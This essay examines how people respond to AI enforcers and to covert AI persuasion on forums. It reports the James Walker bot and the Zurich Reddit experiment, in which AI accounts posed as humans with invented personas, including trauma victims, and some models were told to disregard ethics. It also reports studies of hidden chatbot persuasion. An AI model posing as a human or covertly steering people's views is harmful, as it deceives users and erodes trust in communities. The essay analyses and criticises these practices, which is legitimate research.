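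When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were machines tended to cut their contributions after being rewarded, as if testing how little they could get away with. This pattern disappeared when punishment was also possible. Makovi and colleagues found it only after looking at the data and call it exploratory. It resembles what Tomas might do with a keyword filter, and it suggests that people may probe an enforcer more once they know it is a machine.

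Experiments have tested robots giving orders more often than robots giving rebukes. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had 27 people do the tedious job of renaming computer files by hand. When people wanted to stop, either a human experimenter or a small humanoid robot urged them to continue. 86% kept going to the end with the human, compared with 46% with the robot. With so few people, this gap is only just statistically significant. The robot also differed from the human in its voice, its size and how seriously people could take it, so the gap may not come only from knowing that the experimenter was a machine. Still, the robot seems to have had less authority than the human when neither could fine anyone.

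### Awards from a bot on Reddit

The closest thing to a field trial of this question is a study of rewards. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave Reddit users a badge worth a dollar for a recent post or comment. An accompanying private message began either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop", and the account's name and picture matched the greeting. The message then gave one of four reasons for the award: clear reasoning, empathy, moral integrity or winning a lottery. Including a control group that received nothing, there were nine groups of about 270 users, 2,442 in all.

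Users were significantly more likely to reply to the apparent human, so many of them had clearly noticed the label. But the awards did not make users post more, whoever sent them. Users who won the bot's lottery posted less over the next 12 hours than the control group (*p* = 0.027) and wrote less text in total (*p* = 0.009).

That result isn't an effect of the bot label. Testing for a label effect means comparing the bot's lottery award with the same award from the apparent human, and Oda and colleagues do not list that comparison among their significant differences. They also made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and each comparison between two groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.24 standard deviations or more.

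A moderation team could reuse this design with a warning in place of the badge. Users' responses to the badge may not predict their responses to a warning, because they can safely ignore a bot's award but may lose their account if they ignore a moderator's warning.

### Cooperation with labelled machines

*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) separated the effect of a partner being a bot from the effect of people believing it was one. In the study, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which both players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by exploiting the other. About half played against a person and half against a bot. Within each half, the researchers told some players the truth about their partner and others the opposite.

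The bot ran a learning algorithm that rewarded cooperation, forgave occasional lapses and retaliated against prolonged selfishness, so it was enforcing a norm of a kind. People cooperated with it in 46% of rounds and with human partners in 41%, mainly because cooperation between people declined over time. But believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, whether or not it was one. People cooperated more with a bot they took for a human than with a real person. They cooperated less with a bot they knew to be a bot until late in the game, when cooperation with human partners had fallen to the same level.

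Telling players that their partner was a bot made no significant difference to cooperation in the first round. From the second round, once they had seen one move from their partner, players cooperated less with a supposed bot, whether or not it had just cooperated. Fifty rounds of play did not remove the gap, and neither did telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human.

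Later work suggests the penalty depends on how the machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a different partner in each of ten rounds, knowing whether the partner was a person or a language model. They cooperated with models designed to act fairly about as often as with people, but significantly less with selfish models and with models that almost always cooperated. An enforcer that never penalises anybody might likewise get less cooperation than one that is firm and fair, though the experiment did not test enforcers.

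Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no machine penalty. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three people and one bot. The researchers told participants that the bot was either a human or an AI. Each player could contribute up to 100 tokens a round, and average contributions under the two labels differed by only 0.4 tokens.

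Mutzner and colleagues also ran an *equivalence test* to check whether the data ruled out any difference large enough to matter. They set the limit at 5 tokens, about 0.24 standard deviations, and the data ruled out a difference that large in either direction. Participants were about equally likely to cooperate in a later one-off game, and had similar ideas about what players ought to contribute.

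These results apply narrowly, which is why the title includes the word "bounded". Players saw only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the bot had contributed. Its effect on the others did not differ significantly whether it gave everything or nothing. If players could not respond to the bot's behaviour, they had little reason to respond to the fact that it was a bot. A moderator's warning, by contrast, comes from a named account and concerns one user.

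Players also could not punish each other, and Mutzner and colleagues distinguish following a norm from enforcing one. People remained the majority in every group. Makovi and colleagues likewise found no penalty in groups where players thought only one or two of their partners were machines.

The equivalence test also has two statistical weaknesses. Mutzner and colleagues did not preregister the 5-token limit, and their model treats participants as independent, although members of a group were reacting to one another. If contributions within a group had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would be about 18% larger and the test would still pass, but at 0.5 it would narrowly fail.

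### Persuasion and corrections

The label seems to matter very little when a machine argues instead of playing a game. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI wrote all the messages, but some participants were told that the author was an AI, some that it was a human expert, and some nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels did not significantly affect how far they changed their minds.

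*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for more stubborn beliefs. A language model used facts and evidence to argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly founded belief they held. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced participants' confidence in their beliefs, with no significant difference between the two groups.

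These experiments isolate the effect of the label, with about 2,500 participants in total. But the participants had agreed to take part, and nobody had accused them of anything. The messages also gave reasons that they could assess for themselves. A fact about a bridge collapse is equally good evidence whether it comes from a machine or a person, but the force of "People here don't talk like that" depends partly on whether the speaker belongs to the community.

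Public corrections on X are closer to enforcement. Anyone can tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Grok replies in the thread under its own name, so when it corrects a post, the author and other readers can see that the correction came from a machine. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand examined more than 1.6 million such requests to Grok and a rival, Perplexity, from February to September 2025. They also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate after they read the chatbots' fact-checks. The improvement was about as large as studies of professional fact-checkers have found.

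When participants knew which chatbot had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company and has a public reputation, so users may see it as politically partisan. People won't necessarily find a correction impersonal just because a machine wrote it. If the cycling forum's members came to believe that ForumBot's makers disliked electric bikes, the bot would have much the same problem as Petra.

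In July 2025, X also began a pilot that lets AI write Community Notes, the short corrections that appear beneath misleading posts. X marks these notes as AI-written. Human volunteers rate every note, and X publishes one only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) submitted about 1,600 notes written by their own system and compared them with about 1,300 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI's notes higher.

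The comparison combines the effect of the label with the quality of the notes, so it can't show whether raters rated notes lower because an AI wrote them. But any such penalty was too small to cancel the advantage of a better note. The raters were also third parties, and nobody seems to have tested whether people whose posts are corrected are more likely to delete them, or to post more carefully afterwards, when the note comes from a machine.

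### Which norms the label seems to affect

The machine penalty in games may depend on who gets the machine's winnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed more than 160 studies and found wide differences in what players were told about where a machine's winnings went. In its experiment with 1,198 people, players treated a machine more generously, and returned its favours more, when they knew a person would get its winnings than when they knew nobody would.

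A player who exploits a bot may think that no one gets hurt, but if Tomas ignores ForumBot's warning, he still harms the newcomer. This is a strong reason not to apply the ten-point penalty directly to moderation. The machine label should therefore matter less for rules that protect other members than for norms about how to treat the machine itself.

Honesty is one such norm. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites earlier experiments in which people were more likely to lie and cheat when they believed they were dealing with a machine. The title of an earlier study by Mutzner and others, *Evading the algorithm* (2023), likewise refers to an "increased propensity for tax evasion" when dealing with computers. Much moderation relies on what users report, such as their age, whether they run a second account, or whether a threat was a joke between friends. If a forum handed its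 appeals to an openly automated system, that system might receive more false excuses than Petra would.

Whether the enforcer is labelled a human or a machine probably matters least when breaking a rule carries a real penalty. A suspended account is useless to its owner whoever suspended it, and in both experiments with punishment, the threat worked under either label. But these experiments used fines of known size in games lasting less than an hour, and the players had no history with the enforcer.

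The effect of a machine label is harder to predict when rules depend on reproach. Oda and colleagues cite a trust game experiment in which people felt less anger towards bots than towards people, but also less gratitude, pride and guilt. Less anger should mean less reactance. But a message telling Tomas he has hurt someone is meant to make him feel guilty, so a machine label could also make the message less effective. Whether he behaves better or worse would then depend on which feeling the label reduces more, and the games do not show which that is.

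An AI label can also change how a user sees the sender of a message. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people read messages in which a man thanked, apologised, bragged or blamed. Some versions carried a note that AI had helped to write them. Readers took the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. If Petra sends a warning marked as AI-assisted, Tomas may be less sure both that she dislikes him and that she cares about the newcomer.

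Chatbots can exert social pressure even when people know they are artificial. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song et al., 2025), participants discussed a charity with five chatbots. Average donations rose from $0.23 to $1.04 among participants whose chatbots had profiles matching their own ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and from $0.16 to $0.38 among those whose chatbots had different profiles. One participant wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

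The pilot had only 29 participants, and because none of them thought the chatbots were human, it can't show how much a human label would have added. But it raises the possibility that the group a machine appears to belong to matters even to people who know it is a machine. In that case, users might comply with ForumBot more if its profile picture showed a bicycle.

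## What covert machine moral influence does, and whether it can be justified

The cycling forum's moderators could also leave their software unlabelled and give it a man's name, a profile photo and a few months of small talk about gears, so that Tomas would think another cyclist had asked him to calm down. Two research teams have run such disguised accounts on Reddit, one to reduce abuse and the other to measure how persuasive AI is.

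### A bot called James Walker

In 2019, a bot with an account called James Walker began replying politely to people who insulted someone on r/MensRights, a subreddit where mostly men discuss their rights and social roles. Samurai Labs, a Polish company that makes software for detecting online abuse, ran the bot there and on r/TooAfraidToAsk for about six months. According to *AI Policy and Practice*, a set of company slides by Tempska, the account's invented owner was 43 and loved jazz. Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021) reported in *Artificial intelligence against hate* how the users the bot rebuked behaved afterwards.

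When the company's software detected a personal attack, the bot waited three to six minutes and then replied with a friendly opening and one of three messages:

- Disapproval (208 users) suggested that fellow members don't accept insults, and so aimed at the descriptive norm. One version said that "most of us here express our points without hurtful language".
- Abstract norms (141 users) praised respect and self-control in general terms, and so aimed at the prescriptive norm.
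- Empathy (105 users) reminded the attacker that there are "people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen".

Bilewicz and colleagues measured the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. A control group of 437 users from other subreddits got no reply.

| Message | Attacks per 1,000 comments before | Attacks per 1,000 comments after |
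|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | 23 | 17 |
| Abstract norms | 21 | 14 |
| Empathy | 25 | 20 |
| None | 19 | 20 |

All three messages did significantly better than no message, and there was no significant difference between them.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign users at random, and they kept only users who commented at least as much after the reply as before it. This excludes anyone who withdrew, so the study can't show how many people the bot drove away. Users in both groups had made at least one attack beforehand, and the control group's rate of attacks did not fall, which is evidence against the rebuked users simply returning to their usual behavior. But the bot always replied just after an attack, while the researchers picked a random moment for each control user, so some rebuked users may have been in a quarrel that would have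 ended anyway.

Four of the paper's seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, and the company's software both triggered the replies and measured the outcome. Tempska, one of the four, also credits the bot with a 19% fall in verbal aggression across r/MensRights, from 0.90% of comments in early 2019 to 0.73% that summer. That figure only compares two periods, but the paper reports that a comparison with similar subreddits supports the result.

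To disguise the bot, the team bought an account with a posting history and more than 500 karma points, and chose a male username. Every day one of the experimenters posted a few comments on other subreddits, about octopuses, homework or jazz albums. Tempska says it took eight months for anyone to expose the bot, and that by then users had thanked it in private messages and nominated it as a moderator. The paper does not mention consent, an ethics review or any later explanation to the users.

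### The Zurich experiment

On r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from more than 30 accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users.

The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Language models wrote the generic replies from the post alone. For the personalised replies, they also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. A model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote the third kind. The models wrote 16 drafts of each reply, another model chose the best, and the comment typically appeared about 15 minutes after the post.

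*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that the personalised comments earned deltas 18% of the time, the generic ones 17% and the third kind 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. Knowing personal details about the poster therefore made almost no difference.

The comparison with human commenters is less certain. The researchers did not randomly divide posts between AI and human commenters, and they dropped posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments in total, so the reported rates cover only part of what the accounts posted. A delta shows only that someone acknowledged a good argument. Nobody checked what these people believed or did a month later.

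The accounts' invented personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Moderators later released the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. The model labelled 43% as making a first-person claim to some identity and 65% as appealing to personal experience. The Zurich team said it had read every comment to make sure none was harmful, but Jaidka and Ahmed note that the team had told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications.

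The team told the moderators in March, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the community on April 26. The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the topic's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that it had no power to do so, and that the insights were important and the risks minimal. It did formally warn the lead researcher. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not heeded recommendations from the ethics committee, and that the university would introduce a stricter review process.

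Reddit responded more harshly. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit had banned the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers abandoned the study.

### How a disguised enforcer misleads a community

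A rebuke from another member is evidence about what members think. Suppose Tomas considers it equally likely that his forum is strict, with 80% of members objecting to a comment like his, and that it is lax, with 20% objecting. One member replies and objects. Since this is four times as likely on a strict forum as on a lax one, Tomas should now put the chance that the forum is strict at 80%. If three members reply independently and all of them object, the chance becomes

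0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³) = 0.98.

A bot that objects to every insult would do so on either kind of forum, so Tomas learns nothing about the members from its objection. If all three accounts were bots, his estimate should still be 50%. Instead, one operator's decision has made him almost certain about what his community thinks.

The bot's claim that most people on r/MensRights express their points without hurtful language may be true, since fewer than one comment in a hundred there contained an attack. But the word "us" was deceptive because it presented the reply as another member's view.

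If three people object to Tomas, each of them has to hold that view or at least pretend to. With bots, one operator can produce the same three objections, or three hundred, for little more than the cost of running one account. Jaidka and Ahmed warn about this sort of "artificial consensus". Nobody seems to have tested its effect with covert bots in a real community, although the small charity pilot described earlier suggests that even openly artificial chatbots can exert some group pressure.

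Invented personas also benefit from trust that real people have earned. A male username on a forum full of men makes the rebuke look like in-group criticism, which people tend to take better than criticism from outsiders. A claim to have survived rape is even more persuasive, because readers treat it as first-hand testimony. A human member who lied about this would risk losing every friend on the forum. *Artificial Influence* (2023) makes the related point that AI systems lack people's reputational concerns.

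It also matters whose morals the bot spreads. If Petra objects to every joke about cars, the other members notice and discount what she says. They can't do that if her objections come from 30 accounts with different names. In the James Walker case, a company's software determined what counted as an attack. Its precision was 93%, so about seven in every hundred comments it flagged were not attacks even by the company's own standard. The people who wrote them did not know there was a standard to dispute. If the members had made the account a moderator, the company would also have gained power over the subreddit's rules. Someone who wanted to make the forum crueller could use the same method.

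Finally, discovering the bots makes people doubt real members. Suppose Tomas believes that a share *b* of repliers are bots that always object. He should then expect a reply to be an objection with probability *b* + 0.8(1 − *b*) on a strict forum and *b* + 0.2(1 − *b*) on a lax one. The table shows how confident he should be that the forum is strict.

| Share of repliers Tomas thinks are bots | After one objection | After three objections |
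|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 98% |
| 20% | 70% | 93% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% |

If Tomas suspects that half the accounts are bots, three real cyclists who object will persuade him less than one would have before. This seriously harms a forum that relies on its members to correct one another. Retraction Watch reported that after the Zurich experiment, Gilbert, the researcher who helps moderate AskHistorians, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether r/ChangeMyView could serve its purpose if they didn't.

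### How much covert influence achieves

The best field experiment on hidden persuasion by AI found that it had very little effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited registered voters in three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, participants in one of these groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

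Velez and colleagues expressed the results as support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for one open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so on this measure it could be zero. On a more sensitive index of three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

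One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. Velez and colleagues estimate that being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. The average effect is roughly that share multiplied by the effect on the people reached:

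0.034 ≈ 0.51 × 0.068.

If the covert chatbot had reached everyone, and the people it missed had responded like those it reached, its effect would have been about 0.07, still only a fifth of the open conversation's. The effect was probably also smaller because the covert mentions were brief, totaling 54 words in a typical conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

A bot that rebukes people avoids the first problem because the breach gives it an occasion to speak, but it still has the second, since a reply like James Walker's is only a sentence or two long. The 1-point figure is therefore a poor guide to what such a bot can do, though it is a good reason to doubt that a few hidden words will change anyone's opinions much.

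The participants also knew that they were talking to a machine and that the study might include persuasive content. Only the chatbot's aim was hidden. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator that hides its influence may lose goodwill even before anyone exposes it.

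AI is much more effective when people agree to a conversation. In an experiment reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), people chatted with either a language model or a professional canvasser, without being told which, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people gave 21p more after talking to the model and 7p more after talking to a canvasser. The experiment measured moral conduct with real money, but the amounts were small. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

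In their experiments on political attitudes, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the model lost its lead over coached champion debaters when it had to keep its replies as short as theirs and write them as slowly. The unrestricted model averaged 294 words a reply, which would look odd on most forums. A bot that has to pass for a person may therefore lose much of its advantage. r/ChangeMyView is an exception because its members expect long arguments, and the typical Zurich comment was 226 words long.

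Both experiments were mainly about policies and charity, and there is less evidence about moral judgement itself. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. The participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the first chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

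The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings also drift that way by chance. The neutral cases are a weak control for this drift because their ratings started near the middle on average, where it would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses rule out drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because people found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since someone can notice a persuader's aim and still like the persuader. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts, so a change in what Tomas calls wrong may not change how he treats people.

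Telling people about a chatbot's bias may not protect them either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a chatbot took the user's side in a personal dispute. Warning labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

None of these experiments put people in a group where several disguised accounts disapproved of them, and only the James Walker study measured how people treated others on a forum. Nobody ran the same bot labeled as a bot, so it remains unknown whether the disguise contributed to its effect.

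### The case for hiding the machine

Supporters of disguise can point to the newcomer who wanted advice about an electric bike. A disguised bot might spare people like her some abuse without deleting a post or suspending anyone, and Tomas can still ignore it, argue with it or carry on. The bot also expresses calm disapproval, which people seldom do. In Science in Poland's *Best way to deal with online hate is ‘be polite’*, Bilewicz says that people usually either ignore someone who posts hate or attack them in turn, and that calm disapproval can make the person reflect.

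Labeling the bot might undo this effect. In one experimental game, people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot, and a man who has just insulted someone has a strong motive to dismiss a reply from software. Any cyclist may also tell Tomas that he was rude without asking his permission, so supporters can fairly ask why he should have a stronger claim against a bot that writes the same sentence.

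Bär and colleagues offer the most developed defence of this kind of research. They did not tell X users during the trial that a language model had written some of the replies. They argue that everyone who joins X gives informed consent to receive public replies by accepting terms of service that allow other users to reply to them. Their university's ethics board approved the trial, and they checked the tone of each reply by hand. At the end they told users what they had done and let them withdraw their data, and 15 of 2,778 users did so.

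### Consent, manipulation and publicity

People who accept replies from strangers have not thereby agreed to take part in an experiment, or to let software with a false identity try to influence their behaviour. Appealing to the terms of service can also count against the researchers. Reddit's rules forbade misleading impersonation and the subreddit's rules forbade AI-generated comments, so users who relied on those rules had been promised that this would not happen.

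Telling people after a study lets them protect their data, but not refuse to take part. Few people withdrew, perhaps because they didn't mind or because few of them read the message. An ethics board's approval helps justify a study only to the extent that the board scrutinised it, and the Zurich team also had approval. A company that ran disguised bots permanently would have even less of a defence, because there would be no end point at which to tell people.

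Some questions are impossible to study if participants get a full explanation in advance, but researchers can still ask for their consent. Participants in Velez and colleagues' experiment agreed to take part and knew that they might see persuasive content, but not what the topic or method would be. This may have made them more wary than ordinary users, a scientific drawback that many researchers accept. A community can also consent through its representatives. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView said that they would have refused the Zurich team, but that they gladly help researchers who ask first. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but still argue for experiments conducted openly.

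Another objection is that disguised bots manipulate people, even if the people would have consented. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. The bot seems to fit this definition because it hides who is speaking and exploits Tomas's wish to fit in. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) instead defines manipulation as trying to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator considers mistaken or inappropriate. Whether the bot's operator meets this definition depends on the message. An operator who asks Tomas to think of the newcomer's feelings presumably believes that he should. But an operator whose bot writes "most of us here" wants Tomas to believe that a community member is speaking, and knows that this is false.

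On Noggle's account, a disguised empathy message is less manipulative than a disguised appeal to what members think, but it still misleads Tomas about who is asking. In the James Walker study, for example, a machine sent the reminder that there are people of flesh and blood on the other side of the screen.

Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if it could succeed only while it stayed secret. Sissela Bok similarly argues in *Lying* (1978) that a deceptive practice needs a justification that can be put openly to the people it affects. An operator should not have to announce each disguised reply. Most drivers know and accept that police forces use unmarked cars, and the cycling forum could likewise vote to let its moderators answer abuse from unlabelled accounts.

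Such a vote would remove much of the objection from consent, but neither Reddit project attempted one. The members of r/MensRights liked James Walker enough to nominate him as a moderator, but this shows only that they liked the man they thought he was. The comparison with police cars also fails in an important way, because an officer who stops a driver says who she is and the driver can complain about her, whereas Tomas would never learn who had rebuked him. The European rights to an explanation and an appeal would not help him either, because the reply removes nothing. Members who had voted for hidden bots would also have reason to doubt every stranger who objected to them, as in the table above.

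A defender of disguise can accept all this and still argue that sparing the newcomer matters more than a small deception of the man who abused her. That is a good argument if the deception is necessary, but nobody has shown that a disguised bot prevents more abuse than a labelled one with the same message. Bots that openly enforce rules are already common on Reddit. Until a trial shows a substantial difference, a labelled bot with the same message is the better option, and moderators haven't tried it. If a trial did show such a difference, the question would be harder to settle, and the best case for disguise would be in a forum whose members had voted for it.

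### What the law requires bots to disclose

Under Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give bots on social networks as an example of such systems, according to William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*. A company that launched James Walker in the EU today would therefore probably break the law. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL's *AI Act update*).

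The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed other parts of the Act but left this duty unchanged, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The Omnibus also gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. That separate duty does little for Tomas, who reads comments without software that could detect the marks.

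There are several gaps:

- The duty to inform people falls on the provider of the system and lapses where the use of AI is obvious, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes. Someone who secretly connects a general chatbot to a forum account is not usually its provider.
- People who use AI for a personal, non-professional activity are not "deployers" under the Act, according to another firm, Addleshaw Goddard. A volunteer moderator like Petra might therefore escape the duties that deployers have.
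- A separate duty to label AI-written text covers only text on matters of public interest (Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). A request to be nicer to newcomers hardly seems to qualify.
- The Act exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, and a university might argue that a new Zurich experiment falls under this.

The Act also bans manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. That ban would be hard to apply to a bot that makes Tomas more polite, even if the bot thoroughly deceived him.

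California's bot law, SB 1001, is narrower. As enacted in 2018, it forbids people to use a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if they intend to deceive that person in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It therefore does not cover a disguised bot that rebukes people for insults, and it does not seem to cover one that argues about basic income when no vote on the subject is coming. The law also defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or substantially all, automated, so an operator who added a few human comments a day could at least argue that the account was not a bot.

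Platforms and AI companies have broader rules. Reddit forbids misleading impersonation, and X, in its developer policy, has for years told people who run bots to state what the account is and who is responsible for it. Jaidka and Ahmed point out that OpenAI requires its customers to tell people when they are interacting with an automated system. But these rules work only when someone detects the breach. The Zurich team posted for four months, and Lee said that neither Reddit nor the moderators had known about the research beforehand. Lee has promised better detection, though models that write more like people will make that harder.

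Jaidka and Ahmed argue that disclosure is not enough and that independent auditors should also examine how AI systems build credibility. In the cycling forum, for example, Tomas would know from a label reading "ForumBot, an automated account" that he is dealing with AI, which is the purpose of Article 50(1), but he still wouldn't know that the bot's operator sells electric bikes.
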